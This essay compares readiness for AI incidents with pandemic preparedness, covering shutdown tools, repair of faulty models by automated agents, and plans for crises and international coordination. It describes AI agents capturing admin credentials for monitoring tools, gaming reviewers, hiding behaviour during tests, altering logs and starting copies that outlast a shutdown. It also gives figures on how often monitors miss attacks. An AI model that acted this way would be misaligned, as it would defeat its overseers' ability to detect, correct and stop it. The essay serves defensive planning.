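The best-documented rollback of a deployed AI model is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring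 the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI took longer to find the problem than to reverse it. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Once the company decided to act, it had a simple partial remedy ready within hours and a complete one within about a day. Conditions were favourable, since there was an earlier version that users already knew, every copy ran on the company's service, and the model did nothing to interfere. Developers could therefore reasonably plan on a day for a careful rollback at that scale, though a team facing an emergency might accept more disruption to go faster.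 Developers can rehearse by periodically sending a small share of their traffic to the old version, which also confirms that it still runs.

A developer has to prepare a current list of every place where the model's weights file exists and every service that can load it. Locking the file is easier than finding every copy, as OpenAI found when it had to search for stray versions of its research model. The developer can test the list by locking an old model that nobody needs and having a separate team try to start a copy.

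A compute provider can suspend a customer that has lost control of its systems or won't cooperate. The provider only needs to know which account to suspend, not how the model works. Suspension requires a contact who can be reached at any hour and an agreed way to verify that a request is genuine. The provider and customer could rehearse the procedure together on a small rented cluster. Neither this tool nor any above it in the table can reach copies that have moved to unidentified machines.

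Cutting power stops a model without relying on any software. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep the machines running when the supply fails, so a working switch has to disconnect those as well. Gruetzemacher recommends physically operated rapid-shutdown controls for energy infrastructure, so that no program can override them. An operator could test the switch one hall at a time during planned maintenance, after moving customers' work elsewhere. Nobody will test a whole region this way, and the harm a wide shutdown does to others is a reason to keep cutting power among the last options.

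**Chips that need authorisation.** All the tools so far stop an AI only if somebody acts. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence, so they would stop by default if nobody renewed it. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but that the think tank considers them too weak against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree that every advanced AI chip should include the mechanism. Axios still listed the idea as a proposal after the Hugging Face incident. Any chips sold without the mechanism will keep running whatever governments decide later, so people have to start work on it many years before they need it. An owner could test the mechanism by letting the licences lapse on a few chips and paying security researchers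 to try to revive them.

### Stale tools, untested switches and attackers

Sceptics of stockpiling can point to a lot of waste. HFMA's *NHS under fire over Tamiflu stockpile* reports that Britain threw away 6.5 million units of Tamiflu, worth £74 million, because nobody had kept proper records of how the health service stored them. Shutdown tools would probably go out of date faster than pills, because every new model, server and internal service can leave a gap in a tool that worked last month.

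The US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response maintains its medical stockpile by counting all of it once a year, running exercises, and sending some medicines that are close to expiry for testing. Those that pass usually have their expiry dates extended by 12 to 24 months, and those that fail are removed. Manufacturers can also make products that last longer. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that US regulators approved a freeze-dried version of one smallpox vaccine in March 2025, and that it has since proved to have a longer shelf life. For shutdown tools, the equivalent would be to run the shutdown drill before every software release and hold the release back if the drill fails.

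Keeping shutdown tools ready takes less effort if engineers use them routinely. Japan had little trouble getting flu drugs to patients quickly in the 2009 pandemic, because its doctors prescribed them every winter. Hurt and Kelly cite a study of Japanese children in hospital in which 89% of those with a recorded treatment time got the drug within two days. Countries with central stores were slower, so Hurt and Kelly recommend keeping stocks in hospitals, which can use some of them for seasonal flu before they expire. By this reasoning, the most dependable AI tools will be the ones that engineers use every week, such as those for ending sessions, revoking keys and rolling back updates. Engineers will need drills to practice using the power switch and the weight lock, because normal work rarely requires them.

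The harder objection is that a shutdown switch may work in every drill but fail against an AI that is trying to defeat it. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Monitoring may also miss the attack, in which case no one would know to use the switch. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

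Half the attacks is a poor result, but a halting tool that works half the time is still worth half as much as a perfect one, and under the holding rule that can be far more than it costs. Several tools together do better, provided that they don't fail for the same reason. If three tools each fail 30% of the time (an invented figure) and their failures are independent, all three fail together in under 3% of cases. But if all three depend on one administrator account and the AI has captured it, they can fail together as often as one of them does. In July 2026, agents did gain administrator control and read the credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. At least one switch should therefore be outside the network that the AI can reach, which is the best argument for a physical one.

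An attacker might also want to use the switch. Someone who could suspend all of a provider's customers, or withhold the licences for a country's chips, could demand a ransom or do the work of a sabotage campaign with a single command. They could also pick the moment when defenders most need AI of their own, as Hugging Face did after the break-in. This belongs in the rule as a cost. If q is the yearly chance that someone triggers the tool wrongly, by malice or by mistake, and D is the damage that follows, holding pays when

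p × s × L > c + q × D.

In the invented example, the left side was $600,000 and c was $250,000. Suppose q is 2%. If a false alarm stops only the firm's own agents and costs $5 million, q × D is $100,000. The total is then $350,000, so the firm should still build the tool. If the same command also shuts down the systems of every other customer in the building, at a cost of $20 million, q × D is $400,000. The total rises to $650,000, and the firm is better off without the tool. Designers can reduce q by requiring two people to approve a wide shutdown, though that takes time. They can reduce D by making each switch as narrow as its job allows and by rehearsing the restart as carefully as the shutdown.

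## The case for general capabilities that can be adapted to an unknown threat

After a model is shut down, responders still have to work out what it did, find what it left behind and correct the fault in its weights. They can't finish a remedy in advance, because it depends on facts that only the incident reveals, but they can prepare what they would need to develop one, mainly trained staff, software and computing power.

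A remedy prepared for one threat may not work against the next, as epidemic planners found in 2026. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May. Doctors had a licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, but it was designed against the Zaire virus. A related virus, Bundibugyo, caused this outbreak, and no approved vaccine existed for it. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths, by 29 November. Ervebo may give some protection against Bundibugyo, but nobody could count on that in May. A remedy prepared for a past AI failure would probably work even less well against the next one, because viruses at least come in families that biologists have studied for decades. For example, training data that makes a chatbot less flattering is unlikely to help with agents that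 hide their messages to each other from their operators.

A general capability can be worth more than a specialised tool even if it works less well. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can think of 20 ways its model might go wrong, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year and each costing $10 million. A repair prepared for one of them works 80% of the time and averts the whole loss. By the holding rule, it is worth up to 0.01 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $80,000 a year. A repair team that can tackle any of the 20 succeeds only 40% of the time, and by then half the loss has already happened. The team is still worth up to 20 × 0.01 × 0.4 × $5 million, or $400,000 a year, and it might also help with a failure that nobody thought of. If one failure were far more likely than the others, the developer would do better to prepare for that one.

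### How an mRNA vaccine platform works

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a molecule that cells use as instructions for building a protein. An mRNA vaccine carries the instructions for one protein of a virus. Bare mRNA breaks down quickly, so manufacturers enclose it in a lipid nanoparticle, a tiny ball of fat. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* describes how muscle cells take in the injected particles, release the mRNA and build the viral protein. The immune system then learns to recognise the protein without being exposed to the virus.

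Most of this stays the same from one vaccine to the next, as do the production steps and laboratory checks. To make a vaccine against a new virus, designers change the mRNA sequence so that cells build a different protein. Before COVID-19, Moderna had tried mRNA in lipid particles against Zika virus, a strain of bird flu and several other infections, according to *The 2020 Pandemic*, a review of early vaccine work. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) explains that regulators can draw on what they know from earlier products, which speeds up authorisation.

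Designers of an mRNA vaccine still have to know which protein to encode. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, research on related coronaviruses had largely answered this in advance. Its genome closely resembles that of the first SARS virus, which suggested that both enter human cells in a similar way (*mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms* makes this comparison). They use the spike protein on their surface, which changes shape as it fuses with a cell. A vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the shape the spike has before fusion. Researchers studying MERS, another coronavirus, had found that replacing two of the protein's building blocks holds it in that shape. Both the Pfizer-BioNTech and the Moderna vaccine used this change, and *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* calls it instrumental in producing a strong immune response.

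### What the platform shortened in 2020

Vaccines usually take years to develop and test, but the two mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took less than one year, according to Park, Lagniton and colleagues (2021) in *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*. Moderna's timeline shows where it saved time. *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* gives the date the sequence was chosen, and *Vaccination is the most effective and best way to avoid the disease* gives the dates of most of the later steps.

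| Step | Date in 2020 | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers publish the genome | about 10 January | |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on the sequence | mid-January | a few days |
| Moderna makes the first batch | 7 February | about 3 weeks |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 38 days |
| Final-stage trial begins | late July | about 4 months |
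| Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 30 November | about 4 months |
| US regulators authorise the vaccine | 18 December | 18 days |

The platform made it so quick to design the vaccine and produce the first batch that volunteers were receiving doses about nine weeks after the sequence was chosen. Testing and review took another nine months, about four-fifths of the whole period. The final trial enrolled around 30,000 people and found an efficacy of 94.1%, based on 196 cases of COVID-19. The researchers had to wait for those cases to occur, and a better way of designing mRNA would not have shortened the wait.

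Even with the platform, Moderna also had to prepare for production long before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. On 1 May it began working with the manufacturer Lonza to make a billion doses. Anyone planning an AI platform should therefore ask how long a repair will take to test and deploy, as well as to make.

### The 100 Days Mission in 2026

Governments, companies and health organisations have since tried to shorten the whole process. The 100 Days Mission, launched in 2021, aims to have safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines ready for large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Moderna's vaccine took more than three times as long. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, concluded in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (January 2026) that the target was not yet achievable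 in many areas. Research funding had fallen, most steeply for treatments, and many candidate products were stuck in early stages. The secretariat's full report adds that organisations have done too little to test their systems for activating a response quickly. It also finds that no vaccine platform suits every outbreak, so funders need to support several.

The United States had meanwhile cut its support for mRNA, the best-known platform. On 5 August 2025 its health department, HHS, announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though some contracts in their final stages could be completed. HHS argued that the vaccines fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and said it would fund other platforms, including whole-virus vaccines. Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that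 scientists called the stated concerns about safety and efficacy factually incorrect. A year later the US drug regulator approved an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna, but Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warns that scepticism about mRNA could limit its impact. The United States accounted for 72% of the mRNA candidates in clinical development, so the cuts threatened much of the world's supply of future mRNA vaccines.

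A frozen vaccine stockpile survives a year of budget cuts better than a vaccine development platform does, because the platform consists largely of people who will find other jobs. A developer's AI response team would have the same problem after two years without an incident.

The Bundibugyo outbreak tested the mission. Before the outbreak, CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, had set up six networks of laboratories, trial specialists and manufacturers. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI activated these networks within three days of the international emergency declaration and awarded its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days. Volunteers received the first doses 80 days after the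 first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

After 100 days there was still no approved vaccine, and the outbreak was far from contained. The trial of whether any vaccine prevents the disease began only on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It started with Ervebo, the existing vaccine for the other virus. The first purpose-built vaccine joined on 30 November, 199 days after the outbreak was declared. Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which was seeking $128 million for the programme, so they had reason to stress the shortage of money. They concede that case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support any vaccine rollout. Preparation had again sped up the early steps much more than the later ones. The imperfect stored product reached the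 decisive trial five weeks before the tailored one, which is a good reason to keep both.

### The AI counterparts

An AI response platform would also combine parts that stay the same between incidents with parts that responders fill in each time.

| Capability | Prepared in advance | Known only during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| A vetted model on the responder's own machines | The model, the chips and a record of its errors | The evidence it has to examine |
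| Log analysis | Software that splits up long logs, reads them and cross-checks the results | The format of the logs and what to look for |
| Surge staff | Trained people and contracts to call on them | Which specialists, and where |
| Fast retraining | Research agents, training code, chips and general tests | The faulty model and a way to measure its fault |

An incident in July 2026 shows why organisations need a vetted model ready. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model because hosted ones refused to process its logs, and it did not have time to measure the model's error rate beforehand. Another organisation could do so by testing its chosen model on logs from past incidents that investigators already fully understand, and counting what it misses or refuses to process. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

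Hugging Face's analysis also showed that AI agents can turn a huge log into a timeline within hours. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with authors at Anthropic that is mainly about repairing models, provides more evidence for reusable log analysis. Its agents produced 1,601 training methods, far too many for people to check by hand. After each run, an automated monitor scanned every transcript for signs of cheating, using software that breaks up records too long to read at once. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious transcript in full and confirmed 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4%. Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model still tends to write down such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of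 future models.

There is less evidence for surge staff. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government create an AI emergency response unit and staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies. The paper takes these ideas from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness, and reports no trial of them in AI. The closest thing to a test is CEPI's activation of its networks within three days. Hugging Face also called in outside forensic specialists after the July break-in. A small organisation could arrange such help by contract in advance, but if several organisations were attacked at once, they might all call the same few specialists.

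### Repairing a model with AI agents

Fast retraining has the most detailed evidence. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced problems such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In a study published that August, Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, leaking private information and obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. For each failure, they selected a small open-weight model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

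In each run, four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted the score where all five agents could see it. The rules barred the agents from training the small model on a stronger model's answers, and about three-quarters of the methods used the small model's own outputs instead.

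The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. If a model closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero, so an agent gained nothing by fixing only what one test measured. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

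The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations an automated auditor used to provoke it. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Anthropic also puts the agents'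 lead over the best human proposal for deception at only 20%. The more useful finding for a responder is that an agent costs about $4 an hour and can run around the clock.

In an experiment closer to what a developer would need, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This suggests that a developer could produce a candidate repair within days. But a model that has not yet had its alignment training may be easier to fix than one that is misaligned despite that training.

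The main limitation is that every repair began with a fault that somebody could already measure. A new fault in a deployed model would have no test, and the agents need one to work against, as vaccine designers needed the published genome. Chen and colleagues propose, as future research, software that could turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. One hastily written test would probably not be enough, because when their agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

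Some failures may also take much longer to reproduce. The misbehaviour at OpenAI in July arose among hundreds of agents stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. If each repair attempt needs a run of several days, a team can try only a few, whereas the agents in the study could try about 150. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks or damage abilities outside the three areas measured.

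### Where software has the advantage

A developer has some advantages over a vaccine maker. Copies of a model that run from the same weights are identical, so a repair changes them all in the same way, whereas a vaccine has to work in people of different ages and medical histories. A developer can also ship a repair to every user of a hosted service at once, or within about a day if it is as careful as OpenAI was with GPT-4o. Vaccine makers have to produce and transport doses, and people have to agree to take them.

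Software may have its largest advantage in testing. A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI in parallel and expose them to situations that no ethics committee would allow in a trial on people. Testing took nine months in 2020, but it might take days for an AI if the fault shows up quickly.

These advantages apply only to copies that the developer serves, not to stolen or open-weight ones. Identical copies can also behave differently when they have different instructions or tools, or interact with different agents, so a fix that works in conversation still needs testing in long runs with many agents.

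### A threat that can plan

Flu vaccines need regular updates because the virus changes under pressure. A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, which a virus can't do. It could pass every test of the repair and return to its old behaviour once deployed, so the developer would release the same fault with more confidence than before. An AI that is still running during the response might also read the responders' plans, if they keep them on a network it has entered.

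Responders would be working on a frozen copy of the AI, whose weights do not change between tests and which remembers nothing from one test to the next unless they let it. They can run it thousands of times with small variations and look for mistakes. They can keep some tests out of the repair process, as Chen and colleagues did. They can also reject any repair that makes the model better at recognizing when it is being tested, which was a rule in the experiments on larger models. Keeping plans and tools on separate machines prevents most of the spying.

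This is a good answer for a model that hides its behaviour imperfectly. It is much weaker for a model that reliably recognises tests, because such a model would probably also recognise the tests that responders had held back. A developer that suspects its model can do this would do better to return to an earlier model than to trust a repair.

### A responder with the same fault

Unlike the equipment used to develop vaccines, an AI used to repair a faulty model may have the same fault, because it may come from the same company and have learned from similar data. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the repairs, approved the code and later judged whether the agents had cheated, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three steps. Of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, 26 involved rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by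 chance, and eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) accept that an AI with hidden aims could sabotage the alignment research it does, but they focus on a problem that requires no bad intent. Much alignment research is hard for people to check, so an AI's results may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that it had aligned its model.

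Chen and colleagues reply that repairing known failures is comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can check each repair with tests fixed in advance instead of relying on their impression of the research. This is convincing for the ten failures they studied. But for a new failure, somebody has to write the test first, and deciding what it should measure requires the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

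Responders can also use a model from a different developer, as Hugging Face happened to do. This helps only if the two models have different faults, and they may not, since developers train on much of the same public text and adopt each other's methods. A response team could check this before any incident. It could train a known fault into a small model, give that model's transcripts to the model it plans to rely on, and see whether the second model finds the fault without a hint.

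## The case for agreeing plans and decision-makers before a crisis

Shutdown tools and response teams only help if somebody decides to use them. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had an accurate alert and the means to stop the test, but they let it run. A better shutdown tool would not have changed that decision. The people who first notice a problem may not know whether it counts as an emergency, whether they have the authority to act, or whom to call. An organisation can settle these questions in a quiet week for very little money.

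*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional crisis put to senior officials in separate sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members responding to a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks become a national crisis, so the officials lost time arguing about what kind of event it was. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that their own government had failed. The scenario was about criminal misuse, but a misaligned model could cause both problems too. Because officials may hesitate to act against a model their government has backed, there is good reason to choose the decision-maker before anyone knows whose model is at fault.

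### What two studies want agreed in advance

Somani and colleagues found that detecting loss of control relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and governments to improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing power. They ask developers to write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and they ask governments to consider compulsory incident reports and to protect employees who raise the alarm. They also want developers, government AI institutes and the relevant ministries to coordinate more closely across sectors and borders.

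This agenda is sensible, but someone still has to work out the details. RAND's study leaves others to choose the threshold, which is much harder than agreeing to have one.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, concentrate on decisions that come earlier, when an organisation first puts an AI system to work. They want it to examine three things:

- the deployment context, meaning the task and the setting, with special care for places such as power grids, the military and AI research itself;
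- the affordances, meaning whatever lets the system affect the world, such as an email account or a robot arm;
- the permissions, meaning what the system has authority to do with those affordances, which should be the minimum the task needs.

The playbook is mostly about prevention. It calls for "easy-to-enact" emergency response plans but does not describe what they should contain. However, an organisation that has done this preventive work has a list of everything its AI can access, and responders would need that list to know what to disconnect. Stix and colleagues also offer one possible threshold. They separate minor deviations from serious losses of control by the economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national in scale. This threshold has the advantage that it already exists, but an incident only crosses it after the harm is done.

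Stix and colleagues argue for planning on the grounds that society will probably come to depend on AI systems with enough access to cause a loss of control if they malfunction. Nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction, so every deployment carries some risk. If each deployment carried a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 deployments would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This assumes the risk stays constant. If developers halved it every 100 deployments, the total would stay below 20% no matter how many deployments they made. The argument therefore doesn't support their suggestion that a loss of control is nearly inevitable, but even a risk well below 20% would justify writing a plan.

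### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. Of the fifty participants, seventeen were current or former US officials, some of them very senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One group was all officials, while another had one official among twelve players. Each group played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, with a facilitator as national security adviser. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

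In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

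The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread. A government can't move against China and work with it at the same time, and if it wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, it could make an enemy of the country whose help it most needed.

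Players in every run therefore wanted the government to get better at attributing AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. I think this list is the most useful product of the exercise, because a government can authorise and rehearse these steps even if it can't yet attribute attacks reliably.

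The players also named three capabilities that they wished they had:

- **Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks.** They wanted people who could study an unfamiliar model within days, judge the threat, help to attribute the attack and develop countermeasures. Many noted that most of this talent works in private companies, so the government might have to borrow it.
- **Tougher infrastructure.** They wanted secure communications and backup systems that would keep working through a large attack.
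- **A detailed response plan.** They wanted to know how to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down. Without a plan, they did not know which infrastructure to unplug first and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.

Players in all four runs also wanted a private channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

This evidence is about what leaders would want, which is weaker than evidence about what works. No group received a finished plan, so the exercise couldn't test whether having one improves the response, though RAND intends to try similar tests in later runs. Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. If they were right, a plan has to take effect in the first week, while people are still arguing about who is responsible.

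### Two ways to set triggers

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. It also defines five warning levels above a baseline of zero, similar to Britain's terrorism threat levels.

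| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different deployments, or two signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
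| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrective measures don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and people may have too little time between detecting a problem and having to contain it. The scale would help officials and engineers talk about the same thing, but it does not include an action or a decision-maker for any level, so a government that adopted it would have to add both.

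Gruetzemacher starts from the response and distinguishes circuit-breakers, which are for accidents, from escalation, which is for an AI that resists. Circuit-breakers trip automatically and are easy to reset. In an escalation, each harsher step requires authorisation from more senior people and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Both kinds of response come in three classes.

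| Class | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disrupts one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, limits on the rate of decisions, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it |
| 1: restricts critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a joint international response |
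| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Circuit-breakers should fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the system. Gruetzemacher thinks they are generally a poor fit for Class 2, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. A Class 2 decision needs very strong verification and the highest political authority, and Gruetzemacher concedes that this verification may not be available quickly.

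In an invented example, a firm runs 400 AI agents that order medicines for 200 hospitals. Two groups of agents begin reacting to each other's orders and place thousands of duplicates within an hour. An automatic limit, or circuit-breaker, then pauses all ordering, as intended. This is Level 2 on the warning scale, because it is an isolated incident in real use, and a Class 0 accident in Gruetzemacher's scheme.

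On Tuesday an engineer discovers that some agents altered the order log to hide the duplicates. They also opened accounts with two foreign cloud companies, where copies set up to outlast a shutdown are still running. The case now involves deception, unauthorised resources and self-preservation, as well as concealment and late deliveries, which meets most of the criteria for Level 4. But the incident is not widespread, and it is unclear from the scale whether a single case is enough. In Gruetzemacher's framework the firm now has an adversary. One cloud company closes the agents' account that afternoon, which is still Class 0. The other cannot tell which accounts belong to the agents, so it would have to shut down a whole region of data centres that thousands of customers use, which is Class 1.

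Under Gruetzemacher's rule, a company should take a measure when the threatened harm exceeds roughly the damage the measure itself would do. If the copies could cause €200 million of harm and closing the region would cost €50 million, the company should close it. If hospitals run their patient records in that region, closing it could easily do more damage than the copies.

The incident rose two levels overnight because the staff learned more, although the agents had done nothing new. This dependence on what responders know is the main weakness of both schemes. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell an accident from an adversary during detection, and responders will often have to act before they know. A workable default would be to trip the low-disruption circuit-breaker in either case and keep it tripped until someone has checked for concealment. If the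 Rotterdam firm had simply reset its agents on Monday evening, it would have repeated OpenAI's mistake of 7 July.

Other triggers apply before any harm occurs. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria for involving other countries. Three kinds of event qualify immediately: a developer losing control of its model, somebody taking the model's weights, and an AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tuesday's discovery in Rotterdam would qualify. There is little time to intervene in these cases, and the developer who sees the first step may never see the damage.

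Gomez and Machado tested their criteria on real incidents, compared them with existing rules, and found that thresholds written in legal language can be impractical under time pressure. An engineer cannot determine during an urgent incident whether it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Somebody should translate such phrases into measurable signs beforehand, and check that the person applying the threshold can see the necessary data.

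### Plans that cross borders

The Rotterdam firm needed help from two companies abroad, and a larger incident would need help from governments. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that governments should prepare agreements in advance so that they are ready to use in a crisis. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down refrigerant gases called HFCs. An American-led draft had been ready for years before a deal became politically possible. A similar AI agreement would settle the main obligations and wording in advance, be divided into modules so that governments could choose the ones that fit, and rely on existing enforcement bodies.

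The comparison shows that a finished draft saves time once governments want an agreement, but not that it can help within hours. Kigali was not an emergency, and the draft existed for years before governments were willing to act on it. Ready-made agreements would probably be more useful for writing rules after a crisis than for stopping one.

Some of the think tank's other proposals are better suited to the first days. It recommends private diplomatic channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, red lines that trigger agreed procedures, and emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions. It also proposes cross-border teams of technical experts, based in the international network of government AI safety institutes, and considers them most feasible among allies who already share intelligence. That is realistic, but the Robot Insurgency players most wanted to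 reach China, and a team of American allies would not help them do that.

China has its own emergency planning system, and other governments could at least learn whom to contact within it. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese emergency law covers four phases, from preparation and early warning to response and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, guidelines for generative AI providers set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

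Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model reaches a given dangerous capability. Regulators would require these policies, which fit the first two phases. This approach would spare China from having to create a new emergency organisation. However, Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, so their proposal adds little to the response itself.

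It would help if countries could at least convert between each other's severity scales. China has four severity levels, the Institute for Security and Technology has five warning levels and Gruetzemacher has three classes, and they measure different things. In an afternoon, officials from two countries could rate a dozen invented incidents on both countries' scales, without agreeing on a treaty or revealing how their defences work.

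### Plans that nobody reads

Organisations write many plans that they never use, and a long document doesn't help an engineer who has just been woken by an alarm. Planning can even do harm if managers take the document as proof that they are ready.

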